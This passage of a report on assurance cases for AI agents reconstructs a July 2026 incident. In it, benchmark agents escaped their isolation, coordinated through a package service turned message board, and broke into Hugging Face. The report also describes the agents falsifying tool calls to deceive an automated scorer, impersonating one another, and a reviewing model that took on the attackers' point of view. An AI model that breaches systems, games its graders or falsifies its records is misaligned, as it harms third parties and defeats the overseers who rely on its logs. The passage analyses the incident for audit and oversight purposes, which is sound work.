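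The same problem can affect the document agent's case. If the firm uses two models to look for confidential details in outgoing emails, and trained both on examples labelled by the same employee, both may miss a type of detail the employee overlooked. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes a similar weakness in physical systems, where redundant parts of a robot may share software, calibration or a power supply. A case should therefore list the author and origin of each piece of evidence, along with any labels, specifications or models it shares with the others.

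### Advocacy and paperwork

The operator usually writes the assurance case for its own agent and wants its top claim to be accepted. Critics of the method argue that this encourages the operator to look for evidence that supports the claim and ignore the rest. A long, well-organised document can then give reviewers more confidence than its evidence justifies.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. A firm whose agent has sent thousands of emails without anyone complaining could easily make the same assumption about its agent.

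Templates and language models make assurance cases easier to produce. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) notes that most automated approaches rely on what the model learned in training instead of on documents about the product. The resulting arguments can have a valid form and still be unsound or contradict the facts. The paper proposes having the software search the product's files for evidence to support each claim. That should help reduce invented facts, but searching for supporting evidence could make the case more one-sided.

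Defenders reply that operators will argue for their systems anyway, and that a structured argument is easier to challenge than a folder of test results. A client who reads the email case can see that it covers only attachments. ICO contrasts assurance cases with an older style of regulation that applied general standards to every system and often treated governance as a box to tick afterwards. It argues that an assurance case should start with the project and address that system's specific risks. But a team can fill in an assurance case as mechanically as a checklist, as happened with Nimrod's safety case.

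Limiting the decision that a case is meant to support can also reduce the pressure to overstate. The RobotCorp case argues only that, once the company has installed the planned controls and collected the evidence, it could make a case that the coding agent is safe to deploy. That is enough to decide whether to fund further work, so the argument can hold even with gaps left open.

The most convincing reply is to have someone else try to break the argument. Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited third parties check submitted cases, and that a shared registry keep the approved versions so that later reviewers can trace changes. Eliminative argumentation suits this arrangement because a critic can add defeaters that the operator would rather not mention. Huang's ledger would also make omissions harder to hide, since it lists unaddressed obligations next to established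 ones. But it won't include an obligation that nobody wrote down, which is another reason to let clients help choose what to test. The outside reviewer also needs access to the underlying records and the power to stop the deployment.

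## Reconstructing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside investigators got access to underlying records but no power to stop anything. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). At the time of the attack, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They found one another through an internal service for supplying software packages, which they turned into a message board, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face. The case is a hard test of the methods described so far because it left more records than anyone could read, and some agents tried to falsify them.

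### From the attack to attribution

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board on the package service, which OpenAI had rebuilt two days earlier |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
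| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its agents' involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Comparing the two companies' records showed that OpenAI's agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigation had found the same account and the network name of OpenAI's package service.

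OpenAI had relevant evidence much earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual traffic, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

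Nine days passed between the first commands on Hugging Face's production systems and the attribution. For Australia's Medicare portal, notification came twelve weeks after the access. By then, a firm that keeps its gateway's log for only 30 days would have no entries from the time of the access left to compare.

### The records and their writers

| Record | Who wrote it | Gaps and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
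| Hugging Face's timeline of the intrusion | Hugging Face, with help from outside forensic specialists | Contains only the actions that Hugging Face could recover |
| The main message board | The agents wrote the messages, the package service stored them, and OpenAI copied them on 20 July | Agents had gained administrator access before OpenAI made the copy; some communication took place elsewhere |
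| About 1,300 transcripts | The models wrote the reasoning and tool calls; OpenAI's systems filed them with the results | Some activity is missing; individual actions have no times; agents falsified some tool calls |
| Files in the outside account | The agents stored them, and OpenAI preserved them | Show what the agents stored there, not everything they took |
| The message board used before 6 July | The agents and an earlier copy of the package service | METR saw only one transcript from this period |

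The two reports differ on what happened to the earlier board. METR writes that, by OpenAI's account, the switch to a new copy of the service erased all the messages. OpenAI writes that it took the old system offline and preserved its storage. Both may be true if the messages disappeared from the live service and survive in the preserved storage, but neither report settles this.

The model that drove most of the attack was also unavailable. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so METR couldn't rerun it to see whether it would behave the same way.

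The falsified tool calls are a more serious problem. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved their tasks in the intended way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR found clear evidence of falsified calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it cautions that more ambitious tampering might have left no visible trace.

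The agents belong to the audited party, so their falsified calls break Zhao's assumption that this party never invents anything. OpenAI nevertheless reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. One possible explanation is that the logs were unaltered but recorded false results, and so were still wrong about what the agent did. This happened with the model-traffic log when Dai and colleagues had a harness change a failed test to a passed one.

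Authorship was uncertain on the message board too, because any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total. The signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but at least one agent seems to have followed a signed instruction without checking the signature.

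The published reports of the attack also changed. For example, OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a dated correction preserves a record of what an organisation knew and what changed. Anyone who cites these reports should therefore note which version they used.

### What the investigators could see

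Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt's summary (2026) on Redwood's website comes from the same investigation, so it isn't an independent source.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed that the review would not cover the extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request more data. They also interviewed nine researchers.

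OpenAI didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, worth about \$400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

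For most of the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for the board's address.

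The team tested the larger set for completeness as an auditor would, by drawing another 100 messages and trying to trace each to an agent in the set. It succeeded for 99, and for 93 it found the exact action that had posted the message. If the tracing was correct, one failure in 100 gives a 95% upper limit of about 4.7% on the share of messages written by agents missing from the set. METR estimates that the set contains a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, because many transcripts have gaps.

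The test can't detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting on the board. Both the board and the transcripts also came from OpenAI. A sample of the actions Hugging Face recorded would be a better starting point, because OpenAI had no control over that record.

The larger set changed the findings as well as the numbers. METR first thought a word that kept appearing on the board was a project phase, then learned it was an agent's name. Only on the third visit did it discover that agents had successfully falsified tool calls. A report based on the first selection would have missed the falsification, even if every transcript in it had been genuine.

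### Reconciling the counts

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched in these experiments; the exact number is not public |
| About 1,200 | Agents that took part in the main message board from 8 to 13 July |
| About 700 | Agents on the board that also took part in the attack, according to a model that classified the transcripts |
| 1.2 million | Raw entries on the board, most of them fragments of files |
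| More than 70,000 | Messages and files, after METR reassembled the fragments |
| 17,613 | Actions in Hugging Face's timeline, 9 to 13 July |

These figures count different things, so they don't contradict one another. Dubach got the last figure by adding up the timeline's daily totals. Dividing it by 700 gives about 25, but this isn't a sound estimate of how many actions each agent took, because one script can perform hundreds of actions and the timeline includes only those that Hugging Face recovered. The timeline also starts two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems and includes commands on an outside machine.

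METR's message counts are slightly inconsistent. Its categories add up to 70,288 messages for 7 to 13 July, not counting files, but another table gives 63,363 for almost the same period. Adding the 5,161 files that METR identified brings the total to either 75,449 or 68,524. METR believes that it missed a few thousand messages and a few hundred files, so "more than 70,000" is reasonable for either total.

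The companies' timelines also differ in at least one place. Hugging Face's first recovered command with full administrator rights on an outside machine is from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates its agents' first commands on what seems to be the same machine to 08:30, and their first confirmed administrator access to 11:34. The companies may define these events differently, or OpenAI's records may lack the earlier commands. Determining which explanation is right would require comparing the individual entries.

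### Four claims and their verdicts

The reports make claims about who carried out the attack, how many agents took part, what they reached and why they acted. The table restates these as auditable claims, with the evidence and decision rule for each. The verdicts are an interpretation of the published evidence. No investigator issued them, and they depend on the reports describing their records accurately.

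Zhao's format is for claims about compliance with a policy. The claims here are about what happened, so they use a definition of what counts in place of a policy. A proper audit would have settled the wording before anyone read the records, which is no longer possible.

| Restated claim | Records and writers | Supported if | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one agent from OpenAI's ExploitGym runs executed a command on Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July | Hugging Face's records; OpenAI's transcripts and preserved files | Details that the companies recorded separately match | Supported |
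| Between 650 and 750 agents each acted against Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July | Transcripts, written by the models and filed by OpenAI | A count with checked labels falls within the range | Undecidable |
| The agents got beyond the first production system they entered | Hugging Face's records; OpenAI's records | Both companies' records show further access | Supported |
| The agents reached nothing at Hugging Face beyond what OpenAI lists | The same | A complete record of access shows nothing else | Undecidable |
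| More than half of the agents that joined in the peak hour did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked | Reasoning text, written by the models and filed by OpenAI | The records establish each agent's main motive | Undecidable |

A claim that something happened needs only one authenticated event to support it, so gaps elsewhere in the records don't undermine the claim that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The shared credentials alone would be weak evidence, because some of the Hugging Face credentials the agents used had been exposed on the internet, where others could have found them. But the outside account and the network name make coincidence very unlikely. METR also found that agents' transcripts showed them losing access on 13 July, the day Hugging Face reports cutting it off. OpenAI's admission strengthens the evidence because it counts against the company. This evidence doesn't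 rule out other intruders.

METR got its figure of 700 participating agents by using a model to look for attacks on Hugging Face and activities that clearly supported them, such as searching for exposed credentials. The restated claim is narrower, and METR gives no error rate for the labels. Hugging Face's records probably can't establish the number either, because the agents shared credentials and relayed commands through common channels. Still, hundreds of agents very likely took part. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack.

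**What the agents reached.** OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) says Hugging Face had already reported that the intruder gained higher privileges and moved through its internal systems. The two accounts support the modest claim in the table. The detailed figures are OpenAI's, and METR didn't examine them. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of the incident, but OpenAI chose and hired CrowdStrike itself.

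The claim that the agents reached nothing else is much harder to establish. The transcripts have gaps and contain some false tool calls, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that an access didn't happen. Hugging Face would have to show that its own records include every access to the affected systems.

Accounts of the agents' motives differ. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) gives a similar account based on Hugging Face's post-mortem. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. A model labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the peak hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, so at least 86 received both labels. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and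 solutions or other agents' attempts as the main motive for roughly 30%.

METR didn't have time to inspect these labels carefully and notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Even perfect labels would describe only what the agents wrote, which may differ from what caused them to act. People could read the relevant passages to check a narrower claim, that most of the 100 agents mentioned the scorer before they joined.

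### Reviewing more text than people can read

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Reading all 1,300 transcripts would take about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work, even if each were only that long.

METR therefore gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large groups of other agents. For each of twelve behaviours, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts, the model searched every transcript in full. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read selected passages themselves. The agents produced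 well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team didn't have time to read much of the output from several searches.

Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. A later search for tampering found 96 transcripts containing them but missed others, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

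The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the reviewing model didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

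GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor choice of independent reviewer, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found no specific case in which the model lied about the transcripts, but can't rule this out. A model from another developer would not have taken part in the attack, although it might miss some of the same things.

The timing of events was the best-checked part of the analysis. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the time. To test this method, it hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates for these were within a few minutes. Estimates were less reliable where an agent had rarely seen the time, and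 the worst was off by about nine hours.

The labels for participation and motive had no comparable check. The team could have had people label a random sample of transcripts without seeing the model's answers, then reported the model's missed cases and false alarms. Even a few dozen transcripts would have given readers some idea of how far to trust the figure of 700, though the labelers would have needed help finding the relevant passages.

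OpenAI now plans to rely more on models that monitor agents while they work. It estimates that its current system for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate concerns a different deployment and was made after OpenAI knew what to look for, and readers would need the false-alarm rate to judge it. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the message board but let the evaluation continue.
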